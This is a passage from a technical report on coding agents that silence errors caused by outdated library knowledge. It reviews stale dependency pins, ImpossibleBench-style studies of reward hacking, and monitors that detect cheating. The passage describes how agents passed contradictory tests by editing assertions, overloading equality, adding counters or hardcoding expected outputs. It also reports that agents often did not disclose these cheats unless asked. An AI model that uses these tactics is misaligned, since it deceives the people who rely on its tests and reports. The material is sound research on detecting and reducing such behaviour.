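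The same models produced stale versions every time or never, depending largely on whether the usual tool looked the version up for them. The overall rates therefore depend heavily on how many tasks of each kind the researchers included. Without the GitHub Actions tasks, they drop to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

In the Maven tests, Opus queried the registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek in 14. DeepSeek wrote most library versions from memory, including 5.11.4 for the test library JUnit Jupiter in all three runs of one task, when the latest was 6.1.3. Even when DeepSeek looked up a version, it did not always use the latest one. Twice it used a search service whose index was out of date. In another run it saw that the latest MySQL connector was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

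Some of the stale versions in these counts were justified. Both agents kept a Go package at an older version because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. They also chose old versions of Kotlin for a project that had to run on Java 7. The 29% and 39% measure how often an agent's declared version excluded the latest release, so the rate of false beliefs is lower.

The zero for PyPI doesn't rule out pinning in the running example either. These tasks asked for new features, so the agents had no failing `append` call to work around. An agent that runs `uv add pandas` gets pandas 3. If it then writes `append` from memory, it gets an `AttributeError` and may go back and pin an older version.

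### A hook that blocks stale versions

Sharma and colleagues built a tool, also called YUL, to prevent this problem. It uses a hook, a program that the software around the model runs at a fixed point, in this case just before the agent writes a file or runs a command. The hook checks the package registry for the latest release of each dependency the agent is about to declare. It blocks the action if a dependency is pinned to an exact older release, has a version range that excludes the latest one, or doesn't exist.

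In the researchers' example, an agent tries to write a manifest with NumPy 1.26.4, `pandas<3` and an invented package called `numpyfast`. The hook blocks it and returns a message with a fix for each entry: NumPy 2.5.4, the range `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0` for pandas, and a request to replace `numpyfast` with a real package. The hook also checks the agent's next attempt. The suggested pandas range will become outdated when version 4.0 comes out.

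The researchers repeated all the runs with the hook installed. Of the 42 runs in which Opus first wrote a stale version, 39 (93%) ended on the latest release. For DeepSeek, it was 52 of 54 (96%). Two of the three Opus failures occurred because the version was in an unusual part of a Cargo manifest that the hook didn't read. In the third, the agent kept an older version because the project needed it.

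Sharma and colleagues describe the design as a guarantee against stale dependencies, but that claim is too strong. The hook also accepts any version range that includes the latest release, even though a lockfile can still make the package manager install an old one. And it can't read dependencies that a Python setup script builds while it runs.

The success rates also reflect only which version a run ended on. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's code worked with that version. In the running example, the hook would reject `pandas<2`, leaving the agent with pandas 3 and a failing `append` call. The agent could correct the call, but it could also wrap it in an exception handler or edit the test. Such a hook blocks one form of silencing and should be combined with checks for the others.

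### A true version number mistaken for an attack

DeepSeek's two failures had a different cause. The hook suggested releases newer than the model's training data, and the model sometimes concluded that the message was a prompt injection, meaning text that someone has planted in a model's input to make it follow their instructions. It voiced this suspicion in nine GitHub Actions runs and two Maven runs. In one run, it reasoned that the message might be an attack because it wrongly believed that version 7 of an action didn't exist.

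Suspicion usually didn't lead to a wrong result. All the stale Maven runs ended on the latest release, and in some GitHub Actions runs the model accepted the suggestion after checking it against the official list of releases. In the two failures, the model kept the old version. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can reject a correct fact because the fact is newer than its training, but the effect was rare even under conditions that encouraged it.

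Opus applied similar suggestions without voicing suspicion. The researchers attribute the difference to how the two programs delivered the message. Claude Code labels it as coming from a hook, and its built-in instructions tell the model to treat hook feedback as coming from the user. OpenCode returned the same text as an error from the file-writing tool and never mentioned YUL. DeepSeek therefore saw an instruction of unknown origin in a tool's output, which is what a prompt injection looks like, so some suspicion was reasonable.

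The content of the message probably mattered too. For GitHub Actions, the hook suggests a commit hash, a string of letters and digits that identifies one state of the code, and a model can't recognize a new one from memory. The study also can't fully separate the label's effect from the model's, because Opus ran only in Claude Code and DeepSeek only in OpenCode. Running DeepSeek with a labeled message would easily settle the question.

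Until then, anyone who writes such a check should state in the message where it comes from and how to verify the claim, for example with a command that queries the registry. The agent's standing instructions should also mention the check, because an attacker could write the same label in a tool's output.

### Dependency choices in real pull requests

Studies of pull requests show which dependency versions agents declare in existing projects, but not whether an agent chose a version from memory or in response to an error. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in the AIDev collection. They checked each added or updated version against the vulnerabilities already public when the pull request was opened.

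Agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases (924 of 37,574), compared with 1.64% for people (659 of 40,110). A patched release already existed for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Upgrading to a patched release required a new major version in 36.8% of the agents' cases and 12.9% of the human ones. Agents may be recalling versions from an older generation of a package, which would fit this difference, but the study doesn't test where the choices came from.

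Singla and colleagues also subtract the number of vulnerable versions chosen from the number of changes that fixed a vulnerability, which gives −98 for agents and +1,316 for people. The two groups may have had different tasks, which weakens the comparison. Human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes and agents' pull requests fewer than two, so many of the human ones may have been made specifically to upgrade dependencies. The researchers treat the human figures only as context.

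*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests from the same collection in four languages. Only 1.3% added a new dependency. Of the 2,128 dependencies added, 75.0% came with a version. The share was 100% in TypeScript and Go, 82.5% in Python and 46.9% in C#. Twist and Zhang call this good versioning practice and contrast it with earlier research in which models used outside agents mentioned versions in only about 9% of conversations about libraries.

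By YUL's definition, though, only an entry with a version can be stale. `pandas<2.0`, which Twist and Zhang list as an example of the syntax, would count toward the 75.0%. Their study didn't check whether the versions were current. The presence of a version number shows only that the agent wrote one, so someone judging an agent's change should ask where the number came from.

### When a pin is right

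The latest release isn't always the best choice. Pasiunaite and colleagues cite research on the Java registry Maven Central, which found that 20.1% of upgrades within a major version contained a breaking change, though only 7.9% of the sampled projects that used the packages would have broken. In their own experiment, Claude Code's upgrades without the scanner added known vulnerabilities in 33 attempts. Upgrades can also fail after passing tests. Luo and colleagues mention an automated upgrade at Spotify that passed the company's safety checks in 2026 and then failed for users.

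Some teams wait a few days before they take any new release, in case it turns out to be faulty or malicious. Sharma and colleagues object that this keeps projects on old versions for longer. A hook that requires the latest release would also override these teams' choice to wait. They need a check against their own policy, such as "the newest release that is at least a week old".

Pinning an old version is reasonable when the toolchain requires it. A project that has to run on Java 7 needs an old version of Kotlin, and an agent may pin one while knowing which version is current. A pin is also reasonable when the newer version has a fault. Fujii and colleagues found projects that broke because a newer package calculated something wrongly or used too much memory, and no sensible edit to the project's own code would fix those problems.

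Reproducible builds need exact versions, but they don't have to be old. A lockfile gives everyone the same package versions, and someone can refresh it on a schedule, often with a bot such as Dependabot that proposes upgrades. Without exact versions, a build can change by itself. One upgrade in VulnBump failed because a version range let a database driver move to a new major release.

A temporary hold can also be right when the migration is too large for the task at hand. If thirty files call `append` and a release is due tomorrow, the agent can pin pandas, tell a person and leave the reason next to the pin:

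```
# Thirty files still call DataFrame.append, which pandas 2.0 removed.
# Migration task: PROJ-412. Remove this limit by 2027-01-31.
pandas>=1.5.3,<2
```

A pin with a comment and a deadline still prevents the exception while the outdated calls remain, but it also reports them. The comment names the removed method, which gives the next agent a reason not to add more calls to it. A script must enforce the deadline, as with the expiry date on a suppressed warning. Before extending the deadline, someone should temporarily remove the pin and run the tests, as described in the section on checking a finished change.

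## Editing the failing test

Even if a hook rejects old versions and a linter flags broad exception handlers, an agent can still clear a failing test by changing the test. This does the most harm when little else would reveal the error, as with chained assignment under pandas 3:

```python
def update_foo(df):
    df["foo"][df["bar"] > 5] = 100
    return df

def test_update_foo():
    df = pd.DataFrame({"foo": [1, 2, 3], "bar": [4, 5, 6]})
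    assert update_foo(df)["foo"].tolist() == [1, 2, 100]
```

The new value never reaches `df`, so the column still holds 1, 2 and 3, and the test correctly fails. But an agent that believes chained assignment works has no reason to suspect the code, and may conclude that the test contains the wrong numbers.

### Ways to make the test pass

The agent can delete the test or mark it with `@pytest.mark.skip` so that it no longer runs. This removes the only record that the function should change the third value, so the next reader has to infer the intended behavior from code that does nothing. Deleting or skipping the test doesn't, however, write the misconception down anywhere.

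Changing the expected value to `[1, 2, 3]` is worse, because the test then requires the function to do nothing, which makes the misconception part of the project's specification. If another agent later repairs the function with `df.loc`, this test fails, and the agent may undo the repair.

A looser assertion, such as `assert len(update_foo(df)) == 3`, passes with or without the bug. It makes the number of rows look like the requirement, although that number was never in doubt.

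Many projects keep expected output in separate files, known as snapshots or golden files, and compare new output with them. The testing tools usually have an option that overwrites these files with the code's current output. An agent that uses this option once can replace hundreds of correct values with wrong ones without looking at any of them.

The agent can also replace the failing component with a mock, an artificial object that stands in for a real one during a test. Mocks are useful for things like payment services, which a test shouldn't really call. They are risky with inherited errors, as the running example shows:

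```python
from unittest.mock import MagicMock

def add_row(df, row):
    return df.append(row, ignore_index=True)

def test_add_row():
    df = MagicMock()
    add_row(df, {"amount": 30})
    df.append.assert_called_once()
```

A `MagicMock` accepts a call to any method, even one the real object doesn't have. The test therefore passes under pandas 3, where data frames have no `append`, and fails if someone switches the function to `concat`. Using `MagicMock(spec=pd.DataFrame)` instead limits the mock to attributes that real data frames have, so calling `append` raises the `AttributeError` again.

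Finally, the agent can leave the test alone and write code that recognizes it:

```python
def update_foo(df):
    if df["foo"].tolist() == [1, 2, 3]:
        df["foo"] = [1, 2, 100]
    return df
```

The test is still correct, but the code meets its requirement for only one input. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogs shortcuts in coding tasks and lists code fitted to visible tests separately from changes to tests, snapshots and expected outputs. A reviewer who searches only for changed test files will miss this special case in the code.

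### Tests that no correct program can pass

It is usually hard to prove that an agent cheated on a test, since someone has to judge whether each edit was justified. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided the problem by making the tests contradict the task. They took existing coding problems and changed the tests in one of two ways:

- In a one-off task, they changed a single expected value. For example, a function has to count certain integers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the changed test demands 3.
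- In a conflicting task, they added a copy of an existing check with a different expected result, so that the two checks contradict each other.

The agent had instructions to follow the written description of the task, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to modify the tests. The tests were changed to contradict the description, so a correct program fails them. If the tests pass, the agent must have edited them or written code that departs from the description, which is clear without guessing at its motives. The cheating rate is the share of these impossible tasks that an agent passes, and the ideal score is zero.

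The tasks came from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real issues described earlier, supplied 349 tasks in each version. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles that each need a single function, supplied 103. Agents could read and edit the test files. They could submit up to ten times and received a report of the failed tests after each attempt.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changed tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers kept a changed test only if it failed both with the official repair and with no repair. A test file that doesn't run also fails both times, so this check can't distinguish a contradiction from a broken file. *It's Just a Small Weapon*, which uses the same benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks whose changed test files were broken, for example because they didn't compile. An agent that edits such a file may be repairing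 a real defect, while one that obeys the instructions can't pass, so it is unclear whether these tasks raise or lower the reported rates.

### What the 2025 models did

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 50%, OpenAI's o3 reached 49%, and all eight models averaged 38%. The rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Part of this gap may be because agents had tools for the SWE-bench tasks but not for the LiveCodeBench puzzles. When Zhong and colleagues gave the models tools for the puzzles, most models cheated more.

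More capable models generally cheated more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on tasks whose original version was easy. The researchers suggest that even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code, which takes an agent longer to gain in a hard task.

They found four strategies:

- **Modifying the tests.** A changed test for the machine learning library scikit-learn claimed that copying an object should produce a different class. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion and added a comment explaining why.
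- **Overloading comparison.** A test for the web framework Django required one error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the code in a class that counts as equal to any string.
- **Recording extra state.** Another Django test expected two different results from identical calls. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter so that the second call returned something else.
- **Special-casing.** GPT-4.1 made the documentation tool Sphinx check for the exact attribute name that the test used and return the value that the test wanted.

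Claude Opus 4 sorted the successful cheats into these groups. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder modified tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each strategy in more than 14% of theirs. On one-off tasks, the OpenAI models mostly wrote special cases. A reviewer who checked only changed test files would have caught most of the Claude models' cheats but missed most of GPT-5's on one-off tasks.

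*EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of reward hacking, argues that many of these cheats correct a wrong test, which is arguably what a user would want. The scikit-learn edit did this, since the reversed assertion is true. The agent still broke an explicit instruction and should have stopped and reported the test. But the failure it removed was a false signal, so the edit isn't silencing in this report's sense. The rates therefore cover more than silencing, because they measure how often agents get past a test against instructions. *EvilGenie* also found far less test editing in its own tasks, even though only the ImpossibleBench agents were told not to edit tests.

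### Newer models

All eight of those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the LiveCodeBench tasks with three Claude 5.5 models. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All the cheating was on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%. The smallest and largest models both cheated rarely, which doesn't fit the earlier pattern of more capable models cheating more.

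Every cheat was also a special case in the solution. The agents could edit the test file, but none left an edited test behind. This isn't enough to conclude that newer Claude models have stopped editing tests, because each task has one short function, and the Claude models' edits in 2025 were mostly on SWE-bench, which Ghosh did not run.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and instructions that forbade cheating. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Even when it could see a teammate's successful cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

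Anthropic also runs its own test with impossible coding problems and publishes results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Two summaries of the 2026 cards, *Reward Hacking* and an article on the website allthings.how, give these cheating rates:

| Model | No added prompt | Prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
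| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit a set of only about 40 attempts, so small differences between models may be chance. The rates also aren't comparable with Ghosh's because the tasks differ. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished, but gives no rate for impossible tasks.

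In these results, the rate of cheating among current models ranges from almost zero to nearly half of attempts, so anyone who wants to know how a particular agent behaves has to test that agent.

### How the prompt changes the rate

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four told the agent not to modify the tests. The loosest also told it to pass all tests, while the strictest told it to stop if a test was flawed and not to shape the code around the tests. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated in more than 85% of tasks under the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest, GPT-5 cheated in 1% of tasks and o3 in 33%. The prompt did not significantly affect how many of the original, solvable tasks the models completed.

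Prompt wording had a weaker effect on SWE-bench. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 54% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. The main results came from the strict wording, so those models would probably have cheated more under an ordinary request.

The wording of the prompt also mattered for Sonnet 5.5, which cheated on 22 of 60 one-off tasks with the standard version. It cheated on 8 when Ghosh added a notice that an AI reviewer would read the whole session, and on 6 when the notice said a person would review the work. Adding only the sentence "This session is recorded." also reduced the count to 6. An instruction not to special-case tests reduced it to 1. In each case, the model solved as many of the original tasks as before.

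Telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted can also raise the rate of cheating. When Vaid told lone agents running GPT-5.6 Luna this, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told, even though the instructions still forbade cheating. Many ordinary requests contain a similar sentence, such as "the task is done when all tests pass". A safer version adds that if the agent can't make a test pass properly, it should leave the test failing and explain why.

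### Limiting access and allowing the agent to stop

Hiding the tests reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench to almost zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored that performance and made test edits useless. This worked best for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it couldn't prevent agents from writing special cases for the tests or overloading comparison operators.

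Hidden tests aren't a complete check either. *EvilGenie* describes incorrect solutions that passed every test, including the hidden ones.

Allowing several submissions had a smaller effect. It raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents become more likely to cheat after honest attempts fail.

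Other evidence on that explanation is mixed. In Ghosh's runs, the number of consecutive failed test runs didn't predict which agents would cheat. Of 55 cheats, 16 were in the first version of the code, before the agent had run any test. But Vaid found that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' honest solutions fail, while none did when they saw no earlier work. An agent may cheat without failing repeatedly itself if it can read the contradictory test or see that others have failed.

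Giving agents the option to stop and ask for help was much more effective for some models. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by submitting a fixed phrase that flagged the task for a person. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while performance on the original tasks dropped relatively little. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

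Ghosh's study included a similar pilot with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model run locally. Without a ban on editing tests, the agent changed the contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and reported the edit each time. When the prompt banned such edits and asked the agent to say if the tests couldn't all pass, it reported failure in all 12 runs. With the ban but without that request, it reported failure in 8 of 12 runs. In the other 4, it claimed to be done but still disclosed the problem. The request seems to have helped, but 12 runs each is a small sample, and half of the runs without the request also included a warning that an unfinished task would block a release.

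### Can another model detect the cheating?

ImpossibleBench also tests monitors, which are models that read the record of an agent's run and look for cheating. Zhong and colleagues report that monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 detected 57% to 65%.

Some of the missed cheats came with a plausible justification. In one task, the agent had to make Django's MySQL code use the current option names `database` and `password` instead of the deprecated `db` and `passwd`. The changed test required the deprecated value when both names were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility, which the monitor accepted. The same justification warrants caution when reviewing an inherited error, because "backward compatibility" can describe either a deliberate policy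 or an outdated belief that the agent has kept.

Ghosh's monitor, running on Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 cheats by the Claude 5.5 models and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Fixed rules that searched the recorded actions and changes caught 27 of the 55. The cheats were plain special cases in short functions, so catching them all doesn't show that monitors can now handle large projects.

The agents were also candid when asked. Ghosh ended each run by requesting a report of what the agent had changed and why, and in all 55 cases the agent named the special case. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no text. Such a report is easy to request, but an agent that believes the test was wrong will describe its edit as a correction.

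### When the test is right and the belief is wrong

ImpossibleBench makes its tests wrong on purpose, so an agent can't pass them honestly. When a failure comes from an inherited error, the test is usually right and an honest repair exists. This should make cheating less common, and Ghosh's control runs on solvable tasks offer some support. The monitor flagged five of these runs. In three, the agent had special-cased the code to pass a visible test that accidentally contradicted the task's description. In the other two, the agent had only tried to install NumPy. The monitor therefore found no special-casing in tasks whose tests agreed with their descriptions, though those tasks didn't depend on outdated library knowledge.

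An agent with a misconception can mistake a correct test for an impossible one. If the agent is sure that `update_foo` changes the third value, a test that keeps failing seems to fail for no reason. An agent told to distrust flawed tests could then distrust a correct one. Telling the agent to stop and report is safer. It may wrongly report that the test is broken, but the test remains unchanged and a person can look at the function.

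ImpossibleBench therefore doesn't measure how often agents silence inherited errors by editing tests. The audit of FrogNano didn't separate errors caused by outdated beliefs from other errors either. A direct study would collect tasks in which a correct test fails only because a library has changed, give agents permission to edit the tests, and count how many repair the code.

### Test changes in real projects

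Studies of public projects can show how often agents change tests, but usually not why. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Agents added or changed test files in 23% of their 48,563 commits, compared with 13% of the other commits. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

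The researchers counted a commit as adding a mock if its test files contained a new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". In a manual check of 100 such commits, 94 had added one. The method can't show whether the agent had first seen the real component fail, or whether the mock was a good choice. Agents may also work on different kinds of code, though the gap remained (36% to 28%) in projects where agents were more active.

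Still, the difference is relevant to inherited errors. We can learn about the program from a mocked test only as long as the mock behaves like the real component, and Hora and Robbes point out that a mock can stop matching the real code as that code changes. A mock that an agent writes from memory may be out of date from the start, as in the `append` example. Hora and Robbes recommend including guidance on mocks in the instruction files that agents read.

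In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Of these, 472 (37%) changed a test. Among those 472, 56% only added new test cases, 25% only modified existing ones and 19% did both. Agents rarely deleted tests outright, at least in this kind of work; only three pull requests removed any.

In 30% of the fixes with test changes, the agent had adapted existing tests to the new code. For Codex the share was 52%, but 44 of its 70 cases came from one project, the Mochi compiler, and most of these regenerated golden files. In one case, Codex made the compiler emit specialized instructions for whole numbers and decimals. The only test change renamed instructions in six golden files, for example from `Add` to `AddInt`. That edit was legitimate because the new names were the purpose of the change, but it didn't test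 whether the program had become faster.

New tests can be just as uninformative. In one project, GitHub Copilot added a test requiring a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old, supposedly slow code took about 0.04 milliseconds, so the test would have passed without the fix.

Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes that included a test change to see how common this was. In 28 cases the tests could run on the old code, and in 17 of those they also passed on it. Fourteen of the 30 fixes also changed the program's behavior in a way their descriptions didn't mention, on inputs the tests never covered. The researchers conclude that a changed test is weak evidence that anyone verified the claimed improvement.

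A changed test is also weak evidence of silencing. Any intended change in behavior requires new expected results, and mocks and golden files have ordinary uses. *The Verification Horizon* notes that even a change to the software that runs the tests, which can decide which tests run, may only reflect a real difference between systems. Counting edited tests therefore can't separate good edits from bad ones.

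### When an agent may edit a test

An agent may change a test's expectation if it has evidence, independent of the new code, that the expectation was wrong. This evidence can be a specification, a hand calculation or a decision by the person responsible. The new code's output doesn't count, because that is what the test is supposed to check.

Suppose a supplier sends the dates "13-01-2000" and "12-01-2000", and a test written under pandas 1.5 expects the second to be 1 December. As described earlier, pandas 2 reads it as 12 January, so the test fails after the upgrade. The supplier's format guide gives the order as day, month, year. The old expectation was wrong, and the agent can change it and cite the guide:

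```python
# Supplier's format guide, section 2: day-month-year.
# The old value, 1 December, was copied from the output of pandas 1.5.
assert dates[1] == pd.Timestamp("2000-01-12")
```

The evidence has to show what the program should do, not just why its output changed. An agent could defend changing `[1, 2, 100]` to `[1, 2, 3]` by citing the pandas documentation, which confirms that chained assignment no longer updates the data frame. The documentation is correct and independent of the code, but it only explains why the function fails, not whether anyone wants the third value to stay at 3. It would be enough only if the test were about pandas itself, like the earlier example of a test that checks for a `FutureWarning`.

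If the agent has no such evidence, it should leave the test failing and report the disagreement. If it has the evidence but its instructions forbid changes to tests, it should still leave the test failing and include the evidence in its report. The agent also needs a reason to mock a component that the test used to exercise, such as avoiding a charge for every call to a service. An exception raised by the real component doesn't justify the mock.

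For golden files, the agent should write down the expected difference before regenerating them. In the Mochi case, that would be "`Add` becomes `AddInt` wherever both values are whole numbers". The agent can then compare the old and new files and investigate any other difference as a possible bug before replacing the old ones. After any edit, someone should also confirm that the test can still fail, as the section on checking a finished change describes.

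## What happens after an error has been silenced

When an agent silences an error, the mistake stays in the code and people no longer have a reason to look for it. The damage then depends on what the program does each time it reaches the faulty line.

### Three outcomes

Sometimes the agent has only postponed the failure, for example by pinning pandas below version 2 or suppressing a deprecation warning. The exception appears when someone upgrades the library, perhaps to get an urgent security fix. The missing method's name is in the error message, so the cause is easy to find, but by then there may be thirty calls to replace instead of one.

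The failure can also appear somewhere else. Suppose an agent catches the exception from `append` and returns an empty data frame:

```python
def add_row(df, row):
    try:
        return df.append(row, ignore_index=True)
    except Exception:
        return pd.DataFrame()

orders = add_row(orders, new_order)
total = orders["amount"].sum()   # KeyError: 'amount'
```

Under pandas 2, the program stops at the last line because the empty data frame has no `amount` column. By then `add_row` has finished, so it doesn't appear in Python's traceback, which lists only the calls still running when the error occurred. The message makes the input data look incomplete. An agent that believes this may add an `amount` column of zeros, silencing a second error that was caused by silencing the first.

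The program may also keep running and produce wrong results that spread. If the function returns the old data frame after the exception, as in the earlier `pass` example, the program drops every new order and finishes normally. Someone copies the total into a monthly report, and someone else uses the report to set a budget. Repairing the call later doesn't correct the report or the budget, so someone also has to find every figure that came from the wrong total.

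One silenced error can lead to several of these outcomes. The orders may go missing for months before an accountant compares the total with a bank statement and finds a gap, far from the line of code that caused it.

### Why the pass rate improves and the code does not

In an invented example, a project contains 100 inherited errors. Of these, 70 are loud, and each makes one test fail. The other 30 are silent from the start. The agent corrects 49 of the loud errors (70%), silences 14 (20%) and leaves 7 (10%) visible. So 51 errors survive, 44 of them silent and 7 visible.

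If the agent had left the 14 silenced errors visible, 51 errors would still have survived, but 30 would have been silent and 21 visible. The table includes a third case, in which the agent corrects those 14 errors too.

| What the agent does with the 14 errors | Tests that pass | Surviving errors | Silent | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silences them | 63 of 70 (90%) | 51 | 44 | 7 |
| Leaves them visible | 49 of 70 (70%) | 51 | 30 | 21 |
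| Corrects them | 63 of 70 (90%) | 37 | 30 | 7 |

In general, let *N* be the number of inherited errors and *ℓ* the share that is loud. Of the loud errors, the agent corrects a share *c*, silences a share *s* and leaves the rest visible. Then

surviving errors = N(1 − ℓc)

silent survivors = N(1 − ℓ + ℓs)

visible survivors = Nℓ(1 − c − s)

pass rate = c + s

The share *s* doesn't appear in the first formula, so silencing has no effect on how many errors survive. In the last formula, *s* has the same effect as *c*, so someone who sees only a pass rate of 90% can't tell whether 51 errors remain or 37.

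Silencing also makes later repairs less likely. Suppose a reviewer then repairs every error still visible. All the tests pass in the first two cases, but 44 errors remain if the agent silenced the 14, compared with 30 if it left them visible.

The example simplifies several things. If the agent clears the 14 failures by deleting their tests, the pass rate is 49 of 56, or 87.5%. A pin can silence every error that comes from one misconception at once, and a broad exception handler can add new errors of its own. The formulas also treat all errors as equally harmful. Nobody has measured *ℓ*, *c* and *s* for a real agent, so the example shows only how the quantities relate.

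### Errors that agents don't notice in their own code

No published study appears to follow silenced errors from the agent's edit to their later effects. Three studies from 2026 examine a related problem, errors in finished code that no outside signal revealed to the agent. In most cases the agent had no exception or failing test to remove, so the studies don't observe silencing itself, but they show what tends to happen to an error once it is silent. A silenced error may be slightly easier to find than the errors in these studies, because silencing can leave a suppression marker or an exception handler in the code.

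In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten coding agents could keep a feature working while extending it. Most of the researchers work for Tencent, and one of the agents ran on Tencent's model Hunyuan 4 Preview. They took 73 features from the histories of 53 projects in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. The projects' developers had built each feature in 2 to 10 stages. For one feature, the first stage adds a function that starts a run, and the second adds a function that calls the first one and waits for the result.

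The agent gets the specification for one stage at a time and works in the same session and project folder throughout. Hidden tests grade each stage, but the agent never learns the result. The next stage starts from the code it left. After the last stage, another set of hidden tests checks the whole feature.

Across all ten agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but only 28.5% of whole features did. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and 49.3% of whole features. The researchers attribute 72.9% of failed later stages at least partly to "inherited" errors, meaning errors in code the agent itself wrote in an earlier stage, whatever their source.

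In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

Three language models assigned these labels by reading the agents' logs. One of them, Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the agents tested, and it had the lowest rate of missed errors, 90.2%. But one of the researchers labeled 60 of these stages without seeing the models' labels and matched them on 56, so the overall figure is probably close to right.

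### What a passing self-written test is worth

The agents in FeatureArc could write and run their own tests, and 73.8% of stages ended with those tests passing. Of these stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests of the new behavior, only about two points above the 50.4% rate for all stages. When the agent's own tests failed, 45.2% of stages still passed the hidden tests.

Agents' own tests were least informative in stages that followed a failed one. In 713 such stages, the agent finished with its own tests passing, but only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden tests.

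An agent's tests can miss errors even when they cover every stated requirement. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which such tests passed but the hidden tests failed. Each was either a first stage or came directly after a passed one. In 54.4% of them, the agent had written wrong logic or misread the specification. The researchers examined 60 of these stages, and in 34 the specification explicitly stated the first hidden-test expectation that the code didn't meet. An agent that misreads a requirement can put the same misreading into its test, much as the GPT-5-mini agent described earlier often got both the test and the repair wrong.

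This result may be too pessimistic for inherited errors. A self-written test that calls the real library, such as the row count suggested earlier for `add_row`, can expose an outdated belief because the library's behavior doesn't depend on what the agent believes. The test loses this advantage if the agent replaces the library with a mock or copies the program's output into the test.

Agents also disregarded failures that they could see. They ended 367 stages with one of their own tests failing, and in 321 of these (87.5%) they said the failure was unrelated to their change or predated it. They had checked this by running the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of the 321. This is the closest behavior to silencing in the study, but the failing tests remained in place for others to see. Some of the explanations were probably right, since many of these stages passed the hidden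 tests.

### Defects that agents can repair but don't foresee

An agent that doesn't notice an error might also be unable to repair it. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) separated noticing errors from repairing them with a benchmark called Foresight-SWE, which contains 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first change completed its task but introduced a defect, and the second repaired it. The median gap between the two was 88 days, and the longest was 1,215 days.

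One pair comes from the testing tool Pytest. A contributor changed Pytest to recognize virtual environments, which are separate Python installations for individual projects, by looking for a standard marker file. The change passed review, but environments made with the tool conda don't contain that file, so Pytest began to collect test files from installed packages. The problem surfaced 23 days later.

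The agent gets the task from the first pull request, without any hint of the defect. The researchers then run the tests from both pull requests on its code. On average, eleven models completed the original task in 60.7% of cases, but completed it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 24.5%.

The researchers also gave five of the models the second task with a description of the defect. The models succeeded in 91.2% of cases, compared with 19.9% when they had to foresee the defect.

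That comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because an agent counted as having foreseen a defect only if it also completed the original task, which was usually harder than the later repair. Without that condition, the five models passed an average of 27.6% of the tests for the defect, still far below 91.2%.

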